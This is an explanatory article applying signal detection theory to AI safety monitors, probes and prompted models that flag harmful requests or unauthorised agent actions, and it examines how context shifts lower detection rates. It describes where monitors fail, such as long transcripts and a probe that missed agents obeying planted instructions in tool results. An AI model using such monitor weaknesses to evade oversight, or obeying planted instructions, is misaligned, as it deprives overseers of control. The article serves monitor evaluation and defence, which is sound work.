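# Do changes of context weaken an AI monitor's discrimination or only move its decision threshold?

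## What a monitor decides and how signal detection theory describes it

An AI monitor reads what people ask of an AI model, or what the model writes and does, and decides whether to flag it as harmful. Companies that run large language models use monitors to catch users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons. They also monitor agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling software tools, to catch actions that nobody authorised. Depending on the system, a flag may block a reply, halt the agent or send the transcript (the full record of the conversation or run) to a human reviewer.

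Monitors miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones, and both error rates change with context. A monitor that works well on short chats may miss many harmful cases in long ones. This could be because it has become worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, or because it tells them apart as well as before but needs more evidence before it flags one. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of these two changes.

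### Prompted models and probes

One common monitor is a second language model. The operator gives it an explanation of what counts as harmful and the text in question, and asks for a verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 models in this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model's answer contained the decision itself, so they had no numerical threshold to set. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, told five language models to act as independent quality-control reviewers of an assistant that was sometimes wrong. Each model returned ACCEPT or REJECT, along with a confidence rating from 0 to 100, a reason and the evidence it had relied on.

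As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that developers train on the monitored model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products to get a score for each token, and averages the scores over the whole text. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system flags the text. Because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, a probe costs very little to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

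Researchers also hope that activations contain signs of misbehaviour that don't appear in the text. The evidence is modest so far. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) reworded or reformatted transcripts, ran them through the same model again and trained monitors on the new activations. Those monitors predicted the model's original behaviour almost as well as monitors with access to the original run.

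Operators often combine the two types. A probe can score everything and pass only the uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues used this arrangement to match or slightly beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic with probes as the bottom layer and a model-based reviewer above them. Further automated investigation and a human response follow.

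A context shift is a change in what surrounds the case the monitor has to judge. The most obvious shift is in length. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests before, after or in the middle of very large amounts of computer code. They also changed the type of traffic, from single prompts to conversations of several turns and from ordinary requests to harmless questions about computer security. Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and the text of the evidence fixed. They varied the attached account of how the assistant had checked its work, and whether each customer review offered as evidence was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. A prompt can also state a base rate, the share of cases that are positive. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether language models answer differently when the stated base rate is 20% or 80%.

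### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory dates from the early 1950s, when engineers wanted to know how well a receiver such as a radar set could pick a signal out of noise. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* traces it to two 1954 papers on signals in noisy channels. Psychologists adopted it for psychophysics, the study of how people detect faint lights and sounds, and David Green and John Swets summarised the early work in a 1966 textbook. Researchers have since used it to study baggage screeners and the reading of medical images.

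Suppose a monitor gives every transcript a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. Harmless transcripts will not all score the same. Kramár and colleagues describe, for example, a harmless prompt about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a software flaw. It shares much of its vocabulary with a real attack, so it will probably score higher than a question about cooking. Some harmful requests use bland wording and score low. In its standard form, signal detection theory treats the scores of harmless cases as one bell-shaped (normal) distribution and those of harmful cases as another, with the same spread but a higher average. The two distributions overlap, and the monitor flags any transcript that scores above a chosen threshold.

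| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful case | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates describe the whole table. The hit rate H is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

To get from these rates to the underlying distributions, the theory uses a function called z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a distance from the average, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.01) is about −2.33. Now put the average harmless score at 0, the average harmful score at d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and let both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold lies at t, the share of harmless cases above it is F, which means that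 t = −z(F). The share of harmful cases above it is H, which means that t − d′ = −z(H). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

This is the monitor's sensitivity, the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. (In medicine and machine learning "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate, a different quantity.) The midpoint between the averages lies at d′/2, and the distance of the threshold from that midpoint is the criterion,

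c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means that the monitor is biased against flagging, and a negative c means that it is biased toward flagging. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas to study when language models decide to act. Some sources measure c from a different point, which can reverse its sign. Landy measures it from the average of the noise distribution. In his example, an observer scores 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 noise trials, which gives a d′ of 1.17 and a c of 0.39. Measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal averages, the same observer's c is −0.20.

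A criterion away from zero need not be a fault. The best place for the threshold depends on how rare harmful cases are and on what each error costs. In the midpoint convention, Landy's formula for an ideal observer comes to

c = (1/d′) × ln[(harmless share / harmful share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

If one transcript in a thousand is harmful, a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, and d′ is 3.6, the best c is about 0.64. Kramár and colleagues made this trade-off when they chose thresholds for their probes, giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate.

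A prompted model that returns only a verdict gives no score, and nobody sets its threshold as a number. The formulas still apply because they need only H and F. The criterion they give is specific to one model with one prompt, as *Represented but misread* points out, and rewording the prompt may change it.

### The same fall in hits, from two causes

A hypothetical monitor flags 90% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones in short chats. Its d′ is z(0.90) − z(0.01) = 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6, and its c is (2.33 − 1.28)/2, or about 0.5. The operator then installs it on a coding agent and a customer-service agent, and its hit rate falls to 70% on both.

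Suppose d′ is unchanged on the coding agent. Since z(0.70) is 0.52, z(F) must be 0.52 − 3.61, or about −3.08, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor now flags a smaller share of both harmful and harmless cases, and c has risen to 1.28. Someone may have raised the threshold, or scores for both kinds of case may run lower on code than on chat. Either way, the operator can restore the original 90% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate by lowering the threshold by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

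Suppose that on the customer-service agent, the threshold and the harmless scores stay the same but harmful cases score lower on average. The false-alarm rate is still 1%, but d′ drops to 0.52 + 2.33, or 2.85. Lowering the threshold would recover the lost hits but raise the false-alarm rate. At 90% hits, this monitor would flag 5.8% of harmless cases. That is 5,800 false alarms in 100,000 harmless transcripts, compared with 1,000 for the monitor on short chats.

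| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 90% | 1% | 3.61 | 0.52 |
| Coding agent: d′ unchanged | 70% | 0.1% | 3.61 | 1.28 |
| Customer service: threshold and harmless scores unchanged | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Customer service, if c were unchanged instead | 70% | 5.8% | 2.09 | 0.52 |

The customer-service figures contain a trap. Nobody touched the threshold, yet c went up from 0.52 to 0.90, because the harmful scores moved down and took the midpoint with them. A higher c is therefore weak evidence on its own that a threshold has moved. For c to stay at 0.52 while hits fall to 70%, harmless scores would have to rise as harmful ones fell, as in the last row. (Estimating d′ and c from real data brings further difficulties, especially when one of the rates is close to 0% or 100%.)

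Real monitors can differ in this way too. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and flagged 6.7%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.4 for Flash and 2.5 for Pro, and a c of −0.15 for Flash and 0.25 for Pro. On this pair of test sets, the two models distinguish attacks from harmless questions about equally well, but Flash has a lower threshold for flagging.

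A shifted threshold and weakened discrimination need different repairs. Recalibration, which moves the threshold or rescales the scores, can undo the change on the coding agent. On the customer-service agent, the operator would have to retrain the monitor or change its input. Accuracy alone does not show which repair a monitor needs. Dong and colleagues give an example from a benchmark on when a model should call a software tool. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on examples that need the tool and on those that don't, is 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Yet gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. Since both models distinguish the two kinds of example about equally well, gemma should call the tool more often on this benchmark and Phi less often.

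### ROC curves and AUROC

The same distinction can be seen on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. With an extremely high threshold, the monitor flags nothing, so its point is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right until the monitor flags everything, in the top right corner. The path is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a monitor that guesses at random, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The larger d′ is, the more the curve bulges towards the top left, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

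In the example, the monitor on short chats has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. The coding agent's monitor is further down the same curve, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 70%. The customer-service monitor, with rates of 1% and 70%, is directly below the starting point on a lower curve, so changing its threshold can't return it to the original curve.

Drawing the curve requires several thresholds, and an experimenter can apply them all to the scores a monitor returns. Confidence ratings also work. Landy explains how to treat each boundary between ratings on a five-point confidence scale as a threshold, which gives four points on the curve from one set of answers.

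AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, condenses the curve into a single number. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For normal distributions with equal spread it follows directly from d′. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless score has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, and the chance that this difference is positive is

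AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the inverse of z. The monitor on short chats has an AUROC of 0.995, and so does the one on the coding agent, since moving a threshold leaves the ranking of cases alone. The customer-service monitor has 0.978.

That drop looks small next to a 20-point loss in hit rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far more false alarms than an operator could tolerate, and does not reflect the threshold in use. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models with identical AUROC can have very different criteria and need different interventions.

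Gao (2026) reports an extreme case in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Gao tested how well a probe predicted whether an agent would obey a planted instruction it had read in a tool result. The probe's AUROC was 0.92. If its scores had followed equal-variance normal distributions, it would have caught about 64% of harmful attempts at a 5% false-alarm rate. But at the threshold Gao had fixed beforehand for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases before drawing firm conclusions. The budget was also stricter than a 5% rate per attempt, because it applied to whole cases of ten attempts each. If attempts were independent, a 5% rate per attempt would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of cases.

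Developers who must limit false alarms therefore often compare monitors at a fixed false alarm rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and several separate classifier models this way. It set each threshold so that the monitor refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot traffic, and then compared how many attacks still got through.

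## How to measure which of the two has changed

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate per context are enough to calculate d′ and c, but may not be enough to tell whether discrimination or the threshold changed. The formulas assume that neither rate is too close to 0% or 100%, that the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless cases have the same spread, and that each pair of rates comes from a single context. If any of these assumptions fails, a moved threshold can look like weakened discrimination, or the reverse.

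### Rates close to 0% or 100%

A good monitor raises few false alarms, so a test with a small number of harmless cases may produce none at all. That breaks the formula, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually get around the problem by adding fractions of a case to the counts. Landy describes two ways to do this. The first changes only the row of the table that causes the trouble: an observer with no false alarms in 20 noise trials gets half a false alarm and half an extra correct rejection, for a false-alarm rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The second, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to all four cells of the table whatever the counts are:

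H = (hits + ½) / (harmful cases + 1)

F = (false alarms + ½) / (harmless cases + 1)

Michael Hautus found in 1995 that this second method is less biased. With ordinary counts it makes little difference: for the observer in Landy's example, d′ falls from 1.17 to 1.15. With a count of zero, however, the answer depends heavily on the size of the test. Suppose a monitor flags 70 of 100 harmful cases and none of the harmless ones:

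| Harmless cases tested | Corrected false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.50 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.50% | 3.10 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050% | 4.41 | 1.69 |

An experimenter who tested 1,000 harmless short chats but only 100 harmless long transcripts could report a fall of 0.7 in d′ caused entirely by the difference in size between the two test sets.

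Equal test sets remove that artefact, but they can still contain too few harmless cases to separate the two explanations. For the hypothetical monitor whose hit rate fell from 90% to 70%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% pointed to a moved threshold and a rate of 1% to weakened discrimination. In a test with 200 harmless cases, these rates produce on average 0.2 and 2 false alarms. The chance of seeing none is 82% at the first rate and still 13% at the second, so a test with no false alarms favours the moved threshold without ruling out weakened discrimination. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe the same floor effect in research on human vigilance, where false alarms are often so rare from the start that a stricter criterion can't visibly reduce them. Studies of long transcripts that report only hits provide even less information, since they give no false-alarm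 rate.

Hit rates near 100% cause a similar problem. Going from 99% to 99.9% hits adds as much to d′ as going from 50% to 78%, so one or two cases can change the estimate substantially. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* had this problem with a planned comparison of two estimates of sensitivity, one of them from a multiple-choice test. One model picked the right answer out of four 97.5% of the time, which left too little variation for a useful comparison.

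### Harmful scores that vary more than harmless ones

Some harmful transcripts are blatant and others are subtle, so their scores may well spread more widely than those of harmless transcripts. Suppose harmless scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while harmful scores have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The operator tries three thresholds:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Computed d′ |
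|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 75% | 16% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.00 |

The scores are identical in all three rows and only the threshold changes, yet the computed d′ rises by half. If a context shift lowered this monitor's threshold for flagging, an experimenter with only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per context would wrongly conclude that its discrimination had weakened.

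To detect the problem, the experimenter can plot z(H) against z(F) for several thresholds. When the spreads are equal, raising the threshold by one standard deviation lowers both z-scores by one, and the points form a straight line with a slope of 1. In the example, each step lowers z(F) by 1 but z(H) by only 1/1.5, so the slope is 0.67. In general, for normal distributions, the slope s is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful scores. Once s is known, a more general measure can replace d′:

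d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The measure d_a is the distance between the averages divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In the example it is 1.57 at every threshold, which gives an AUROC of Φ(d_a/√2), or 0.87. Because s can't be estimated from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate, the calculation needs data from at least two thresholds, and preferably more.

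The spread of the scores also affects how many harmful cases a monitor catches at a given false-alarm rate. A monitor with equal spreads and a d′ of 1.57 has the same AUROC of 0.87 as the monitor in the example, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it catches only 22% of harmful cases, compared with 41%. A context shift could change the spread of the harmful scores, and with it this hit rate, without changing AUROC.

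### Pooling contexts

Suppose a monitor scores short chats and coding transcripts, and that d′ is 2 in each context. Harmless chats average 0 and harmful ones 2. Coding transcripts all score two points higher, so harmless ones average 2 and harmful ones 4. AUROC is 0.92 within each context.

Mixing equal numbers of cases from both contexts gives a lower AUROC. Half of all comparisons between a harmful and a harmless case are within one context, and the harmful case scores higher in 92% of them. A quarter are between a harmful chat and a harmless coding transcript, which have the same average score, so the harmful case scores higher only half the time. The remaining quarter are between a harmful coding transcript and a harmless chat, and the harmful case scores higher in 99.8% of them. The overall average is about 0.84. That figure measures how well one common threshold would serve both kinds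 of traffic, but it is not evidence that discrimination is weaker in either. Subtracting 2 from every score on code would bring the pooled AUROC back to 0.92.

Pooling can also overstate how well a monitor separates harmful cases from harmless ones. If 90% of the harmful cases in a benchmark are coding transcripts and 90% of the harmless ones are chats, the same scores give a pooled AUROC of 0.98, in large part because the monitor scores code higher than chat.

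### Scores that slide past a fixed threshold

Even an accurate measurement of c doesn't show why c changed. The threshold may have moved, or both distributions may have shifted while the threshold stayed in place. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outward than when they point inward. They simulated observers classifying lines of 5 cm and 7 cm as short or long. Perceived length varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observers answered "long" whenever it exceeded 6 cm. The tails changed only the perceived length, yet d′ stayed the same and c changed, as would have happened if the observers had moved their threshold.

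A change in perceived length and a change in threshold can produce exactly the same hit and false-alarm rates. If outward tails add 0.8 cm to the apparent length of both lines, the hit rate rises from 80% to 93% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 43%. An observer who sees the lines correctly but lowers the threshold from 6 cm to 5.2 cm will produce the same two rates. No amount of data on hits and false alarms can distinguish these observers, and neither can a full ROC curve.

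Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which the manipulation shifts only the signal distribution. In those experiments, they read c as a pure measure of the decision. That works if c is measured from the noise distribution's mean, but not if it is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. The exception would seldom cover monitors anyway, because a long transcript or an added explanation accompanies harmless cases as well as harmful ones.

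This ambiguity is much less of a problem for a probe than for a human observer, because an operator can log every score the probe computes, whereas nobody can directly observe how long a line looks to someone else. If harmless transcripts used to average −3 and now average −4, and the threshold is still 0, the scores have moved. Lowering the threshold by 1 would compensate under either explanation, but the operator can use the scores to help find the cause and to check whether different contexts need different offsets.

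A prompted language model that returns only a verdict is more like the human observer. Asking it for a confidence rating helps trace the ROC curve, but the model may use the rating scale differently in a new context. A fall in its average rating could mean either that it detected weaker evidence or that it gave the same evidence a lower rating.

### The belief-bias dispute

Psychologists disagreed for years about whether the believability of a conclusion changes how well people discriminate valid arguments from invalid ones or only changes their response bias. In studies of this effect, called belief bias, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from two premises. For example, one argument says that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, and concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is believable but does not follow,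 and people call arguments like this valid about 70% of the time. They do so only 10% of the time when the terms are rearranged so that the conclusion, which still does not follow, is the less believable claim that some cigarettes are not addictive.

In signal detection terms, valid arguments are the signal and calling an argument valid is the equivalent of flagging it. Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2014), in *When more data steer us wrong*, give the acceptance rates from a 2010 experiment by the same three researchers. The last two columns follow from those rates:

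| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted (H) | Invalid arguments accepted (F) | H − F | d′ | d_a if s = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.94 | 0.93 |

For about thirty years, researchers took the larger difference in the second row to mean that people reason more accurately about unbelievable conclusions, and they built theories to explain why. But H − F is independent of the threshold only if an observer who becomes more willing to say "valid" gains hits and false alarms in equal amounts, which makes the ROC a straight line with a slope of 1. On a curved ROC, H − F changes as the threshold moves. Using d′ instead shrinks the gap between the conditions but doesn't close it. The gap disappears if valid arguments also vary more in apparent strength than invalid ones, with a slope of 0.82 on the z-transformed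 ROC.

That calculation shows only that one curve could fit both conditions, since a straight line on z-score axes can pass through any two points. Dube, Rotello and Heit tested this by collecting confidence ratings, which gave them several points for each condition. The ROC curves were bent, consistent with the unequal-variance model, and accuracy did not differ between believable and unbelievable conclusions. They concluded that believability changes only how readily people accept an argument.

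Another of their experiments used abstract arguments, with nothing to believe or disbelieve. They told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and another group that 15% were, although half were valid in both. Rotello and Heit (2014) used these data in *The neural correlates of belief bias* to criticise a measure popular in brain-imaging research, which compares accuracy when belief and logic agree with accuracy when they conflict. When they treated the 85% group as the believable condition and the 15% group as the unbelievable one, accuracy was 74% for "agreement" and 44% for "conflict". Changing how many valid arguments people expected was enough to reproduce a pattern that neuroscientists had attributed to competition between two systems of reasoning.

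If a measure mixes up bias and accuracy, a larger sample will only make the false difference more statistically significant. Rotello and colleagues give an example from police work. A meta-analysis of 72 tests with 13,143 participants compared line-ups that show suspects one at a time with the older method of showing them all together. The ratio of correct to mistaken identifications, H/F, was 7.72 for the one-at-a-time method and 5.78 for the older one. About a third of US police precincts adopted the one-at-a-time method. Later studies with ROC curves, covering 5,411 participants, found no such advantage and some evidence that the older method was better. The one-at-a-time method had produced a higher ratio because it made witnesses less willing to choose anybody.

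The same mistake is possible when evaluating monitors. The hypothetical monitor with 90% hits and 1% false alarms has an H/F of 90. After its threshold rises, it has 70% hits and 0.1% false alarms, so its H/F rises to 700 although its d′ is unchanged. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful, rises with H/F when the share of harmful cases stays the same. An increase in precision is therefore poor evidence that a monitor has become better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

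Klauer and Kellen disputed the new account of belief bias in 2011. They argued that the ROC curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", and that the bend in the 2010 curves did not settle how such answers arise. Straight curves fit a different kind of theory, which Landy calls a threshold model, in which the observer either detects the signal or doesn't, and varies only in how often to guess against that internal state. Klauer and Kellen argued that a model of this type described the data better and that belief bias was more than response bias. Dube and colleagues defended their interpretation in a rejoinder.

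Later experiments gave mixed results and did not restore the old consensus. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, used ROC curves and found that believability affected accuracy on complex arguments but not on simple ones. Other experiments avoided the threshold question by showing people two arguments at once and asking which was valid. A general readiness to say "valid" can't help in this task, and for an ideal observer the share of correct choices equals AUROC. Trippas, Verde and Handley, in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found no belief bias in two experiments of this kind, but they did find an effect of belief in a third, where participants could see only one set of premises at a time. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, varied believability both within and between groups of participants, and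 favored the explanation that believability shifts the criterion without changing discrimination.

On balance, this evidence suggests that the main effect is on response bias, though accuracy also rises or falls under particular conditions. Tests of AI monitors will probably show a similar mixture. For example, a change of context might weaken a monitor's discrimination on subtle attacks but not on blatant ones, and averaging over both would hide the difference.

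### Does temperature only move the criterion?

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token. The model scores every possible next token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at a high one it often picks others. Because the division doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, changing the temperature resembles changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms in a psychology experiment, which should move a person's decision threshold without affecting what they can perceive.

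*LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested this analogy in 2026 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with and without instruction tuning, and on an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, making 168,000 trials in all. Correct answers counted as signal and wrong answers as noise. Each trial's score was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If temperature moved only the criterion, correct answers should outscore wrong ones equally often at every temperature.

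To get an ROC curve for each condition, the experimenter sorted the scores into 20 bins, used the boundaries between them as thresholds and applied the log-linear correction. The experimenter then fitted normal distributions with unequal spreads to each curve. Before collecting any data, the experimenter had decided to treat changes in AUROC of up to about 0.016 as no change in the main test.

The actual changes were far larger. AUROC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures, depending on the model and question set. The criterion also moved, from about −2.88 to about −1.40. The slope on z-score axes was below 1 in all 42 conditions, which means that scores varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Formulas that assume equal spread would therefore have been unsafe to use in any of them.

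The models' accuracy fell at high temperatures. The untuned Llama model's, for example, fell from 59.2% to 33.6% on one set of questions. Changing the temperature changes the answers themselves, so each setting produced a different set of correct and wrong answers to tell apart. When a psychologist changes the rewards in an experiment, people still see the same stimuli. Similarly, changing the temperature of a monitor that reads finished transcripts doesn't change the transcripts.

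The evidence that temperature changes more than the criterion comes mainly from AUROC, and the fitted values of d_a are less consistent. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, AUROC rose from 0.738 at the lowest temperature to 0.809 at the highest, while d_a went only from 1.43 to 1.50, with overlapping confidence intervals. For Mistral at a temperature of 1, the fitted d_a was 1.97, but under the normal model the measured AUROC of 0.713 corresponds to a d_a of only about 0.8. Sparse bins explain part of this gap, since using bins with equal numbers of cases lowered Mistral's estimates to between 1.45 and 1.59. The paper's printed formula for d_a also applies s to the hit rate, although its definition of s requires applying it to the false-alarm rate. This may be a misprint.

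The disagreement also affects the study's second conclusion, that instruction tuning mainly changes how readily a model responds. The evidence for this is that the tuned and untuned Llama models had nearly the same d_a at a temperature of 1 but different criteria. However, their AUROCs were 0.773 and 0.836, a difference about four times the main test's margin for "no change", so the evidence for a pure criterion shift is weak.

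Two smaller results matter for designing monitor tests. Telling the models to be liberal or conservative did not shift the criterion in graded steps. The conservative prompt moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25, so an instruction to be careful may affect more than the threshold. The choice of comparison cases had a larger effect. The d_a was about 0 in most conditions when correct answers from the answer key were compared with the model's own wrong answers, which tend to be fluent, and between 1.7 and 3.4 when the wrong answers were picked at random.

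### A minimal experiment

To tell the two apart, an experimenter should test the monitor on the same actions in both contexts, for example in a short transcript and a long one. The actions should include harmful ones and harmless ones that resemble them. If the actions differed between contexts, discrimination could appear to change only because the harmless cases were easier in one context. The monitor's prompt, temperature and other settings should also stay the same.

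The monitor must return graded scores. For a prompted model, these can be ratings from 0 to 100 or the probability it assigns to the word that would flag the case. If nearly all the ratings are 0 or 100, they provide little more information than a plain verdict.

The number of harmless cases needed depends on the false-alarm rates being compared. With 1,000 per context, a monitor with a 0.1% rate produces one false alarm on average and a monitor with a 1% rate produces ten. If five or more false alarms count as the higher rate, the first monitor will be misclassified about 0.4% of the time and the second about 3% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases, even if none of them causes a false alarm. Harmful cases are usually harder to collect, but with only 100 of them, a measured hit rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly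 61% to 79%.

The experimenter first applies the original context's threshold unchanged in the new context and records both error rates. The next step is to draw a separate ROC curve for each context and compare AUROC and the hit rate at the false-alarm rate the operator can accept. Resetting the threshold in the new context to restore the original false-alarm rate shows how much of the loss is recoverable. For the hypothetical coding agent, the whole drop from 90% to 70% is recoverable, and for the customer-service agent, none of it is. A real monitor may well recover only part of the loss, say to a hit rate of 80%, in which case half of the lost hits came from the position of the threshold and half from weaker discrimination at that false-alarm rate.

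Because the same actions appear in both contexts, the experimenter should compute margins of error by resampling whole actions, each with all its versions, instead of treating every transcript as independent. The experimenter should also decide in advance how large a difference between the curves must be to matter. Otherwise, when a test with too few cases finds no significant difference in discrimination, the experimenter may mistake that result for evidence that only the threshold moved.

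## Context that makes a monitor more or less willing to flag

A monitor may flag a transcript in one context and let the same transcript pass in another. Sometimes it should, as when an operator learns that an attack is under way, which makes a borderline case more likely to be real. But a monitor's verdicts can also change in response to context that gives no evidence about the case, such as a sentence about what will happen to a model that fails its audit.

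### The ideal criterion

The evidence in a case is its likelihood ratio: how many times more common its score is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Multiplying this ratio by p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence of harmful cases, gives the odds that the case is harmful. Flagging is the cheaper choice if those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. An ideal monitor therefore flags when

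likelihood ratio > β, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

For two normal distributions with equal spread, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the score's distance from the midpoint between the averages. It reaches ln β at a distance of

c = ln β / d′,

which is Landy's formula for the best criterion in a shorter form. Prevalence and costs affect only β, and the evidence affects only the likelihood ratio. In human memory experiments, for example, changing the payoffs or the share of old items can shift the cutoff for calling an item "old", as *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models* (2026) notes.

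If the prevalence rises from 20% to 80%, the odds of harm rise from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. The log-odds of every case should then rise by ln 16, or 2.77. How much this changes the monitor's error rates depends on how good it is. With equal costs for both errors, the ideal rates are:

| d′ | c at 20% | Hits / false alarms at 20% | c at 80% | Hits / false alarms at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.39 | 19% / 3% | −1.39 | 97% / 81% |
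| 2.0 | 0.69 | 62% / 5% | −0.69 | 95% / 38% |
| 3.6 | 0.39 | 92% / 1% | −0.39 | 99% / 8% |

The weaker a monitor is, the more it should rely on the base rate rather than the evidence. Under the formula, the best c also changes with discrimination. In the earlier example, where one transcript in a thousand is harmful and a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 0.64 at a d′ of 3.6 and 1.15 at a d′ of 2. A higher c in a new context can therefore be the right response to weaker evidence.

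### Stating the base rate

*Represented but misread* compared language models with this ideal. Six open-weight models read German texts and answered whether a human or an AI had written each one, so answering "AI" corresponds to flagging. A sentence in the prompt put the share of AI texts at 20%, 50% or 80%. Each text's score was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", so the experimenter could measure how far the sentence moved each score. The experiment tested both the base version of each model, which had only learned to predict text, and the post-trained version, which its developer had turned into an assistant.

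| Model | Shift in log-odds, base | Shift in log-odds, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| *Ideal observer* | *2.77* | *2.77* |

The base models moved only 6% to 51% as far as the ideal observer. After post-training, five of the six moved 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as it did. Prompted monitors are normally post-trained, so this overreaction is the more relevant result for them. Part of it may be a matter of scale, because post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds to the texts themselves. The shift also depended on wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first. An operator who writes "about 1% of these transcripts are harmful" into a monitor's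 prompt therefore can't predict how far the threshold will move and has to measure it.

The sentence stating the share mainly changed the criterion (c), not discrimination (d′). Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so c could not move. Across all 72, the average change was 1.19 in c and 0.14 in d′. Still, the 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 comparisons, where about four would be expected by chance, though those changes had no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough at both shares, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

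A pure change of threshold would shift every text's log-odds by the same amount. The base models came close to this, with the shift's standard deviation across texts at most 0.33. In the post-trained models the standard deviation reached 3.14, so some texts moved much further than others, which can change their ranking. The average change in d′ was small, but this is only limited reassurance, because most of these models could barely tell AI texts from human ones and so had little discrimination to lose.

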